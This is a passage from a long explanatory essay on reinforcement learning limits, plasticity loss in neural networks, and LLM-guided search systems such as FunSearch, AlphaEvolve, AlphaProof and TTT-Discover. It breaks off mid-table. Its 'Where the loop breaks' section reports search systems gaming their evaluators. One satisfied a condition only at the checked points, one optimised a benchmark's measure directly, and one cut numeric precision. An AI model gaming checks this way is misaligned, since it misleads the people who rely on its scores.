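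They had also expected the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems it solved. On the hardest AIME problems, it had done so for five out of six, with a seventh case unclear. Guessing therefore cannot explain all of the base models' successes, though seven problems are too few to be conclusive for AIME. Guessing also cannot explain the crossing in programming, because a program has to pass a set of tests and a lucky guess almost never will. The objection weakens the evidence from mathematics at very large k much more than the evidence from code.

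### New skills from old ones

Sutton's complaint that nobody knows exactly what a model's training data contained also applies to pass@k on standard tests. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing 25 operations on strings of letters, with meaningless names. One removes repeated neighbours, so "aab" becomes "ab", and another puts marks around each letter. The researchers first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to perform each operation when given only its name. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the correct final string, and tested the model on combinations of operations that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning stage.

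Reinforcement learning on single operations raised accuracy on them to about 90 per cent, but accuracy stayed below 25 per cent for two operations in a row and near zero for three or more. Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 5 to about 30 per cent and on chains of four from 1 to 15 per cent, although the model had not been trained on chains that long. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to the same pairs, accuracy on chains of three rose by less than one percentage point.

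Reinforcement learning also changed the kinds of errors the model made. Afterwards, it seldom ignored part of a chain or misread the order, and 55 per cent of its remaining failures came from getting a single operation wrong. It had improved at combining operations in general, and some of this improvement carried over to the Countdown number puzzle. A model that already knew the basic steps of Countdown solved 35 per cent of harder puzzles after practising combining operations only on strings.

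On the harder chains, the trained model stayed well ahead of the model it started from, even with many attempts. On the easy ones, the gap closed as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had also found. Yuan and colleagues argue that a test made up mostly of problems a base model can already solve will hide any new skill. Whether combining known operations counts as a new ability is debatable, but a mathematician who proves a theorem from familiar lemmas does much the same thing, and people usually consider that an achievement.

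Other experiments also indicate that a model has to practise combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) describes models that learned two mathematical skills well through reinforcement learning but then mostly failed on problems that needed both. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy usually stayed near zero. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practising only the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

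The same approach works with larger models and ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, models trained on these pairs averaged 69 per cent accuracy with 4 billion parameters and 78 per cent with 30 billion, compared with 40 and 58 per cent for models trained on single problems. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether training let the models solve any problem they couldn't solve before.

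*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with Yuan's. Its model could already solve single problems in a branch of algebra. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems substantially improved its performance on those chains if earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two, and did nothing otherwise. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning extends an ability to combine steps but does not create one. The results probably differ because Yuan's Llama had already been trained on functions inside functions, which are common in computer code. If so, reinforcement learning in both cases extended a general habit that the model had learned earlier by imitation.

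A model can also learn unevenly this way. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the shapes of the expressions a model built in Countdown. The model learned to handle shapes it had not seen in training, but it mastered balanced ones such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deep, lopsided ones. It remained weak when the complicated part came on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)). An overall pass@k score would not show these differences.

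### Experiments with known pretraining

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled everything their models learned. They trained small models, with 100 million parameters each, from scratch on generated arithmetic word problems with a known number of steps. Pretraining covered problems of 2 to 10 steps. The models then received reinforcement learning on one of four ranges of difficulty. An answer counted only if every step was correct, which removes most of the worry about guessing.

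On problems of 2 to 10 steps, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy but never pass@128, whichever range of problems the model was trained on. Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 per cent when the model was trained on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the base model solved occasionally. The gain extended to problems of 15 to 20 steps, which the base model almost never solved. Training only on the hardest problems was much less useful because the models had too few successes to learn from.

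Zhang and colleagues think this explains most of the disagreement. Yue's models practised on school and competition mathematics, which pretraining had already covered well, so there was little to add. Yuan's operations were new, and pairs of them were just hard enough. The account also fits the failures, since models that practise only single skills aren't rewarded for combining them, and a model that has never seen a combination may not produce one for the reward to strengthen. It explains less well why trained models stop solving problems they could once solve. The loss of variety that Cui and colleagues measured is a more likely explanation.

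As a model improves, the problems useful for training it get harder, so developers would have to keep finding new ones that it solves only occasionally. They can also use imitation to extend what the model can solve. Zhang and colleagues added a stage of ordinary next-token training, called mid-training, on problems near the edge of the model's ability. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8 per cent better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

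*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to full-sized Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. It uses pass@k to find problems at the limit of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose. This shows that training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model, but the new reasoning patterns came from the teacher, so it does not show that reward alone can do this.

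Another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments bears more directly on whether human text limits what a model can learn. They varied the setting of the problems, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, but kept the arithmetic the same. Pretraining included long problems in one setting but only the simplest two-step problems in another. Reinforcement learning could carry the longer reasoning over to the second setting, even for problems of 20 steps, if that setting made up 1 per cent of pretraining, but not if it made up 0.1 per cent or less.

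One per cent of their pretraining text is still about 100 million tokens, and a model thousands of times larger may need a much smaller share. If large models have a similar threshold, reinforcement learning would work well on subjects that people have written at least a little about, but badly on those with almost no writing. An entirely new field of study would fall below the threshold, so another source, such as a teacher, a simulator or the model's own recorded experiments, would have to provide the first examples.

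## How earlier training can make later learning harder

Even if a teacher or a simulator supplies the first examples in a new field, a model's earlier training can make learning from them harder. The model may have lost plasticity, or the new training may cause catastrophic forgetting of what it already knew.

Forgetting happens because a network's skills share the same weights. Training on new examples changes each weight to reduce the error on those examples, even if an earlier skill depended on the weight's old value.

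Loss of plasticity has several possible causes. One common type of unit (an artificial neuron) outputs zero unless its total input is positive. If training makes a unit's total input never positive, slightly changing its incoming weights doesn't affect the error, so gradient descent doesn't update them and the unit keeps outputting zero. Other units may come to duplicate one another. Weights also tend to grow during training, so a step of a given size changes them proportionally less. Preventing forgetting can conflict with preserving plasticity, since freezing a network's weights would stop it from forgetting but also from learning.

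### Head starts that backfire

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested a very simple head start. They trained an image-recognition network on a random half of a set of pictures until it stopped improving, then continued training on the whole set. A second network of the same design started on the whole set with random weights. Both learned the training pictures equally well, but the network with the head start usually did worse on new ones. These are the results for an 18-layer network trained with Adam, a common version of gradient descent:

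| Pictures | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy after the head start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds) | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |

The result is surprising because the first half was a fair sample of the whole. Ash and Adams point out that if a network's initial weights act as a prior, a prior learned from relevant data should help. Yet even a few passes through the first half did some harm. Some training settings closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch, and the final weights bore little resemblance to those learned from the first half.

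Ash and Adams got better results by multiplying every weight by a number below 1 and adding a little random noise before each new round of training. When they supplied CIFAR-10 pictures a thousand at a time and multiplied the weights by 0.6, the network matched the accuracy of networks trained from scratch and trained much faster. They think this works because a trained network makes large errors only on new pictures, which then dominate its training. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident about the old pictures, so both old and new pictures influence what it learns next.

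They also trained networks on one set of pictures before moving to a different set. The earlier training often helped when the second set was small, but with enough data, starting from random weights frequently gave better results. This fits the contrast between Go, which allows many more attempts, and work that allows only a few hundred. However, these were small image networks, and the amount of data at which random weights became better varied unpredictably with the data used.

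### Networks that stop learning

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta studied much longer sequences of tasks. They trained a small network on thousands of tasks in turn. In each task, it had to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder on average. On early tasks, the network classified up to 88 per cent of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did little better than a network with no hidden layers, and with some settings it did worse.

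In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to a hundred. It kept training on the old kinds, so forgetting was not the main problem. At first it did better than networks retrained from random weights at each stage. It fell behind after 40 kinds, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

The most severe failure came in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot earned reward for moving forward efficiently, and a standard algorithm improved its performance for about 3 million steps. Performance then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode, although its surroundings had not changed. An agent's behaviour changes the data it learns from, so the learning problem can change even when the environment stays the same. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual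 Learning* (2023), mentions related work on "primacy bias", in which what an agent learns early harms its later learning.

The ant's network had never seen human data, so an agent that learns from scratch can have this problem too. Such an agent may be more exposed to it, because it is supposed to keep learning indefinitely.

Simple remedies often helped. A small penalty on large weights let the picture-sorting network keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks. It helped the ant less, because the weights became too small for the agent to commit to good behaviour.

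### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error. Dohare and colleagues' version, continual backpropagation, also replaces a few little-used units with fresh ones as training proceeds. After each ordinary update, it does the following in every hidden layer:

1. It adds one to the age of each unit and updates a running estimate of how useful the unit is. If h is the unit's output and the w's are its outgoing weights, the new estimate is 0.99 × the old estimate + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|. A unit scores low if it is usually quiet or if the next layer gives it little weight.
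2. It counts the units older than a set age and adds a tiny fraction of that number to a running total.
3. When the total passes one, it picks the least useful of those older units, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. It also resets the unit's age and usefulness to zero and subtracts one from the total.

The zero outgoing weights stop the new unit from immediately disturbing what the network has learned. They also make the unit look useless, so the algorithm doesn't replace new units until they have had time to develop. In the experiment with a hundred kinds of object, the algorithm replaced one in 100,000 units per update, or about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. This was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. The ant kept improving for all 50 million steps when the algorithm was combined with a small penalty on large weights.

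Dohare and colleagues say that a systematic study of large language models was not possible at the time because a single training run cost millions of dollars. But they found that larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones on a simpler problem with handwritten digits.

### Longer pretraining and fine-tuning

More pretraining can also make a language model harder to train further. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The copies with more pretraining were better before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 3 per cent lower on a test of following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent lower on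 a set of science questions. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

Springer and colleagues explored the cause with much smaller models of 15 to 90 million parameters. They added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights and found that it did more damage after longer pretraining. More pretraining therefore helps the final model only if it improves the model faster than it makes it fragile. They also proved a version of this for a simple linear network that learns its strongest features first. If d is the network's width and γ the size of the noise, learning another feature of strength σ makes the noisy network worse whenever σ is less than 2dγ². Later features are weaker, so they eventually fall below this threshold.

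This fragility looks more like forgetting than lost plasticity. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that heavily pretrained models change too readily. They attribute this to the usual practice of reducing the learning rate, the size of each training step, towards the end of pretraining. Large steps keep a model away from weights where a small change greatly alters its predictions, and smaller steps let it settle there. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, forgetting after fine-tuning rose sharply at the point in pretraining when its developers began to reduce the learning rate.

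However, Springer's small models all finished pretraining with a learning rate of zero, and those trained longer were still more fragile. Longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so the experiments don't fully separate the effect of longer training from the effect of low rates. Forgetting alone may not explain why OLMo-1B got worse at following instructions, since that was the skill it was being taught. Rofin and colleagues did not study how well their models performed on new examples of the fine-tuning task.

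Developers can reduce the problem without changing the training text by using more weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters and found that more weight decay than usual generally made them better after fine-tuning. In one heavily trained model with a billion parameters, tripling the usual amount made next-token prediction slightly worse but noticeably improved results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. A developer who judges a base model only by how well it predicts text may therefore choose one that is harder to teach.

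### How long a language model stays plastic

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested plasticity more directly. They trained language models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, switching languages every 5 billion tokens. After every rotation they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy.

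Earlier training helped the larger models at first. The 314-million-parameter model's score for learning Vietnamese improved by more than 1.5 per cent over the rotations, while the two smallest models began to get worse after the first rotation. Eventually all the models began to decline. The researchers also trained three smaller models on a constant mixture of the eight languages, and these declined too, so sudden changes of task cannot be the whole cause. Silent units and growing weights were common, but neither reliably tracked the decline.

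The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, and T is the number of blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula puts the start of the decline at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, which is consistent with Springer's results. For a model with 70 billion parameters it gives roughly 60 trillion, four times the 15 trillion that Llama 3 was trained on. For 8 billion parameters it gives about 10 trillion, so the small version of Llama 3, also trained on 15 trillion, would be past the point of decline.

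These figures extend the formula far beyond the models used to fit it. The measured effects were also small. The experiment compared each model's score with its own score after the first rotation, so it doesn't show that a model with random weights would have learned Vietnamese better.

Large pretrained models evidently can learn a lot more, as R1-Zero did in mathematics after pretraining on nearly as much text as Llama 3. But one further stage of training is a much easier test than learning new tasks for as long as a model is in use. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mention a 2026 study that continually trained models with more than a billion parameters, but on only eight tasks, which they think may be too few for a loss of plasticity to appear.

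### Adding continual learning to a finished model

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". In ordinary gradient descent, the size of each weight's change is the slope of the error multiplied by a step size that all weights share. Sutton would have the network learn a separate step size for each weight. Most would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that needed to change. He would also keep adding random units, as continual backpropagation does.

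Javed favors starting with a new model because, in his view, these step sizes have to be learned along with the knowledge they protect. A finished model has no record of which weights can safely change. He said that updating all of them on a single example damages what the model has already learned. Cursor's pooled updates avoid this, but an agent with one stream of experience has no other streams to pool with its own.

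The argument is reasonable, but neither Javed nor Sutton cited an experiment showing that the step sizes cannot be learned later, for example by training a finished model on a mixture of old and new text. Measuring the usefulness of units, the other part of the cure, seems easier to add because an algorithm can start doing it at any time. Ash and Adams designed their trick for networks that had already been trained. Even if Javed is right, the new model he wants could still begin with human text.

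### New brains and used networks

A newborn animal grows a new brain from its genome, so it doesn't inherit any damage that learning did to its parents' brains. Pretraining passes on the trained network itself, including any silent units or fragile weights. This is a weakness in the comparison with evolution, although developers often avoid the problem. Dohare and colleagues note that the usual way to add a lot of new data is to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together.

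Evolution also gave animals a way to remain plastic after birth. Javed gave the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. Pretraining alone doesn't provide a mechanism for such relearning, so engineers would have to build one into the training method. Continual backpropagation is one attempt, and Dohare and colleagues compare its cycle of random variation and selection to evolution.

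## How search with a language model finds new mathematics and algorithms

Variation and selection can also improve a model's answers without changing its weights. A person writes an evaluator, a program that scores any proposed solution to a problem. The language model proposes a solution, usually as code, and the evaluator runs and scores it. The system stores the better solutions, then shows the model a few of them and prompts it for an improvement. This cycle repeats thousands or millions of times.

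An evaluator can pick out a rare good answer from a model's many attempts. It also lets the system build on partial successes. Suppose a solution needs five improvements and the model has a one in a hundred chance of making each. The chance of making all five in one attempt is one in ten billion, but a system that stores each improvement it finds needs only about 500 attempts on average. This works only if each improvement raises the score. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, it did not for animals that couldn't learn.

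### FunSearch and the cap set problem

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) used such a loop, called FunSearch, on open problems in mathematics, including the cap set problem. In this problem, a point in n dimensions is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if they add up to a multiple of 3 in every position, as (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1) do. The problem is to find the largest cap set, which is a collection of points with no three on a line. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. Mathematicians know the largest size only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions, there are 6,561 points and far too many collections to check.

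The researchers wrote a short program that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The model had to write only the function that gives each point its priority, not a list of points. The initial function gave every point the same priority. The evaluator ran the program and returned the size of the set.

Each prompt contained two stored functions, with the worse one labelled version 0 and the better one version 1, and the model had to write version 2. The system kept several separate populations of functions, called islands. Every four hours, it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a top function from a surviving island. The model was Google's Codey, which was trained on a lot of code, and its weights stayed fixed throughout. The results took about a million samples.

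In eight dimensions, 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. At that rate, about 24 runs would give an even chance of at least one success.

FunSearch's other result on cap sets depended on people reading the code. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly as Cⁿ, and mathematicians had proved that C lies between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that the program treated certain groups of three coordinates alike, which gave its output a symmetry. They restricted the next search to objects with that symmetry and raised the bound to 2.2202.

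FunSearch also found a better rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. The usual "best fit" rule puts each item in the fullest bin that has room. FunSearch's rule does so only when the fit is very tight, which avoids leaving small gaps that no later item will fill. On a simulated set of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the new rule used 0.03 per cent more than that minimum.

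### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from a single short function to whole files of code. It used two Gemini 2.0 models, a fast one that made many suggestions and a stronger one that made fewer but better ones. It needed thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve developed a new optimisation program, some of the changes taking 15 rounds of mutation, and that program found the method.

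The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, was sceptical about the result's value because the method seemed to need complex numbers even for matrices of real numbers. One complex multiplication takes three real ones, so the method could need from 50 to 144 real multiplications. Two weeks later, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, presented a method that avoids this problem.

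Davis's other reason for doubt still holds. If a program multiplies large n×n matrices by repeatedly dividing them into 4×4 blocks, the work grows as n^2.807 with 49 multiplications and as n^2.792 with 48. The best theoretical methods achieve about n^2.37 but are completely impractical. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* presents reaching 47 multiplications as an open problem but warns that more computing power alone might solve it without providing mathematical insight.

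Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Many of the results it matched may already be optimal. Davis complained that the team had described only the problems where AlphaEvolve improved on the record and had not said how much human effort each one took.

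*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) later answered much of this complaint by reporting on 67 problems, including those where AlphaEvolve fell short of known results. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result on most problems and beat it on several. Preparing a problem usually took at most a few hours.

For most problems, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that search for a solution rather than construct one directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far. One slow call to a language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Programs that explored widely tended to do well early on, while those that made fine adjustments did better later.

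The researchers also asked AlphaEvolve for programs that would work at every size of a problem. It generalised better when they showed it good solutions only for small sizes. This is a little like Zador's suggestion that a small genome favours general rules.

### How much the pretrained model contributes

Older evolutionary methods change programs at random, using a list of allowed changes that someone has to design for each problem. A pretrained model has learned what working code looks like, so many more of the changes it proposes are worth testing. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model in FunSearch used little information about the problem and mainly supplied varied, valid programs that occasionally contained a good idea. The choice of model made little difference to their results, as long as the model had been trained on enough code.

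They also think human code gave the model a useful bias towards short and symmetrical programs. One of their objects contains 237,984 vectors, but the program that generates it is only a few lines long. The bias helped here because the problem had solutions with a simple structure, but it could be a disadvantage when the best solution is irregular.

Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. They tested both on an autocorrelation problem, where the aim is to find a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of its mirror image. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls to beat the published record, but it still cost less, at a few dollars in total. On a harder problem about Nikodym sets, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions.

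*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the approach does not depend on one company's software. A newer model may need less of the surrounding system. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) tested an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, on a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets so that the differences between members of one set and members of the other are spread as evenly as possible. Lower scores are better, and the best human result was 0.380927 and AlphaEvolve's was 0.380924. The open model reached 0.380906 with 25,600 independent attempts and no stored solutions. However, each attempt could run its own optimisation code for ten minutes, so the process still involved a lot of search.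 *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that people working with general models had also settled open problems by early 2026.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. One problem was to find small Nikodym sets. A set of points is a Nikodym set if every point in the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a plane of q² points, where q is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, without telling it how, and it found several ways to do so.

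None of these comparisons removes pretraining entirely. The closest contrast is AlphaTensor, which Fawzi, Balog and colleagues based on AlphaZero and trained without a language model. Their paper, *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), turns matrix multiplication into a one-player game. A method with r multiplications is a sum of r terms, each multiplying a combination of entries from one matrix by a combination from the other. The player has to reach the correct product with as few terms as possible.

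AlphaTensor found better methods for multiplying matrices than any people had designed, so a system can make mathematical discoveries without human text. But people had to turn the problem into a game first, and Davis says DeepMind conceded that it could not extend AlphaTensor beyond matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known methods for 14 matrix multiplication problems and also worked on dozens of unrelated problems. This suggests that pretraining mainly helps a system work on more kinds of problems, although the two systems are almost three years apart and differ in many other ways.

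### AlphaProof

Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch because a proof is either valid or not, so an evaluator has no obvious way to score one failed proof above another. AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), addresses this by learning to evaluate unfinished proofs, much as AlphaZero learned to evaluate unfinished games.

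AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step. At each stage, a network with 3 billion parameters suggests possible next steps and estimates how many more the proof needs. A tree search tries out the suggestions. Each step lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then imitated about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Reinforcement learning required far more problems than people had translated into Lean, so a Gemini model turned about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million formal ones. Wrong translations were still useful because they gave AlphaProof more statements to prove or disprove. AlphaProof then learned from its own attempts, and Lean confirmed every success. People supplied the topics as well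 as the initial proofs, since even the mistranslated problems came from human ones.

When AlphaProof cannot solve a problem by search alone, it can train further on variants that a language model writes, such as simpler or more general versions of the problem. The variants it solves give it successes to learn from before it can solve the original. The table shows the percentage of problems AlphaProof solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads, excluding geometry, and from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A TPU is a Google chip for AI.

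| Average computation per problem | Method | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one TPU | Search | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 TPU hours | Search | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 TPU days | Training on variants | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 TPU days | Training on variants | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Hubert and colleagues say that such training often solves problems that more search alone cannot, but the table doesn't establish this because the shortest training run used 100 times as much computation as the longest search. On the Olympiad problems, each tenfold increase in computation, whether for search or training, added about four or five percentage points.

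At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry after two to three days of training on each. One was the competition's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, another Gemini model proposed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score.

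AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. On past Olympiads, after the longest training, it solved about 76 per cent of number theory problems but only 20 per cent of combinatorics problems. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed stock of concepts, whereas research often requires new ones.

The two kinds of search can work together. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a finite three-dimensional space. Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system, then proved a formula for the size of one construction, and AlphaProof turned the argument into a formal proof checked in Lean. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

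### Learning during an attempt on one problem

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use stored solutions to improve the next prompt, but they do not update the model's weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead train the weights while the model works on a single open problem. In a run costing about $500, their method, TTT-Discover, makes 512 attempts, adjusts the weights, and repeats this 50 times.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, which can make a model settle for safe solutions. For a discovery, only the best solution matters. TTT-Discover therefore gives each attempt the weight

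w = exp(βR) / average of exp(βR)

where R is the reward and β controls how strongly training favours the best attempts. Leaving aside a small penalty for moving away from the original model, it makes an attempt more likely in proportion to w − 1. Suppose three attempts earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Measured against the average reward, their advantages are −1, 0 and +1. With β = 2, they become −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so training now discourages the middle attempt as well.

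Most attempts start from a stored solution. The rule for choosing one resembles AlphaGo Zero's rule for choosing moves, but it uses the best result that has come from a solution so far instead of the average. The researchers tested both parts of the method on a program for graphics processors. The best human-written version took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training of the weights | Starts from stored solutions | Best time (microseconds) |
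|---|---|---|
| Favours the best attempts | Yes | 1,203 |
| Raises the average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Favours the best attempts | No | 5,274 |
| None | No | 5,352 |

Training achieved almost nothing without stored solutions, which helped a great deal on their own. The system beat the best human program only when it used stored solutions and also trained the model to favour the best attempts. These results come from single runs on one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that further tuning might improve the weaker versions.

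On Erdős's problem, TTT-Discover lowered the record to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Its solution was asymmetrical and had 600 pieces, while AlphaEvolve's was symmetrical and had 95. The method also produced programs that would have won two past programming contests, though one program started from an earlier AI system's entry. It did not beat AlphaEvolve on another autocorrelation problem or the best human program on a second graphics-processor task.

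Three similar methods, EvoTune, MiGrATe and ThetaEvolve, also update a model during the search. Comparing ThetaEvolve with TTT-Discover can help test whether starting from a known solution limits a search. On the autocorrelation problem that Georgiev and colleagues used for their tests, AlphaEvolve had reached 1.50317, where lower is better. ThetaEvolve started from that solution and reached 1.50314 with one that looked very similar. TTT-Discover started from random solutions and found a different one that scored 1.50287. It also used a much larger model, so its random start may not explain its better score. When both methods used 8-billion-parameter models and neither started from AlphaEvolve's solution, TTT-Discover reached 1.50525 and ThetaEvolve reached 1.50681.

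These methods partly achieve the continual learning that Javed wants, and they avoid its hardest part. The trained copy has to solve only one problem, so it doesn't matter if it forgets everything else.

### Where the loop breaks

All of these systems need an automatic evaluator. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require experiments by hand, which rules out much of natural science. The score also has to reward partial progress. For example, Georgiev and colleagues searched for a way to arrange cylinders so that each touches all the others. Counting touching pairs would have given no credit for a near miss, so they based the score on the distances between cylinders, and the search became faster and more successful. TTT-Discover currently works only with graded scores like this.

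People still decide what counts as a better solution, even when the search goes beyond human solutions. Writing a good evaluator can take much longer than the few hours Georgiev and colleagues usually needed. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues mostly chose problems from the literature that already had a precise quantity to improve, which probably explains much of the difference.

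A search can also exploit mistakes in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes checked at only a limited number of points that a function met a condition, such as never being negative. AlphaEvolve then found functions that met the condition at those points but violated it between them.

A score can mislead even when the evaluator works as intended. TTT-Discover improved a method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity, raising its score on a standard benchmark from 0.64 to 0.71, partly by adding steps that directly optimised the benchmark's measure. Eric Sun, a biologist who reviewed the result, warned that such gains may not lead to new biological insights. The reviewers of the graphics-processor program noted that it saved time partly by storing numbers less precisely. The competition's rules allowed this, but it could cause errors in full-scale use.

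The loop can lose variety, just as ordinary reinforcement learning can. If the system keeps building on its best few solutions, it can get stuck where no small change helps. FunSearch's islands reduce this risk by running several searches separately, and TTT-Discover gives extra weight to stored solutions it has seldom tried. Using only the strongest model can also narrow the search. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes did better when it occasionally used cheaper models too, perhaps because their suggestions, though usually worse, were different.

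## How far the discoveries go beyond what people knew

FunSearch found a record-size cap set, but people had invented the concept of a cap set. Silver and Sutton's version of the ceiling claim is about such concepts. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that a system trained on the thought of an earlier age would reason in that age's terms. It might explain a physical problem by spirits if its text were 5,000 years old, or by Newton's mechanics if its text were 300 years old. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton expect that an AI system will have to do the same.

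The example that Patel gave on Sutton's behalf, of a model trained on text from 1900 that could not come up with relativity, sets a very high standard. Almost no physicist has ever met it, and a system could fall well short and still discover a great deal. A scale makes it easier to see how far each discovery goes:

| Grade | What the system did |
|---|---|
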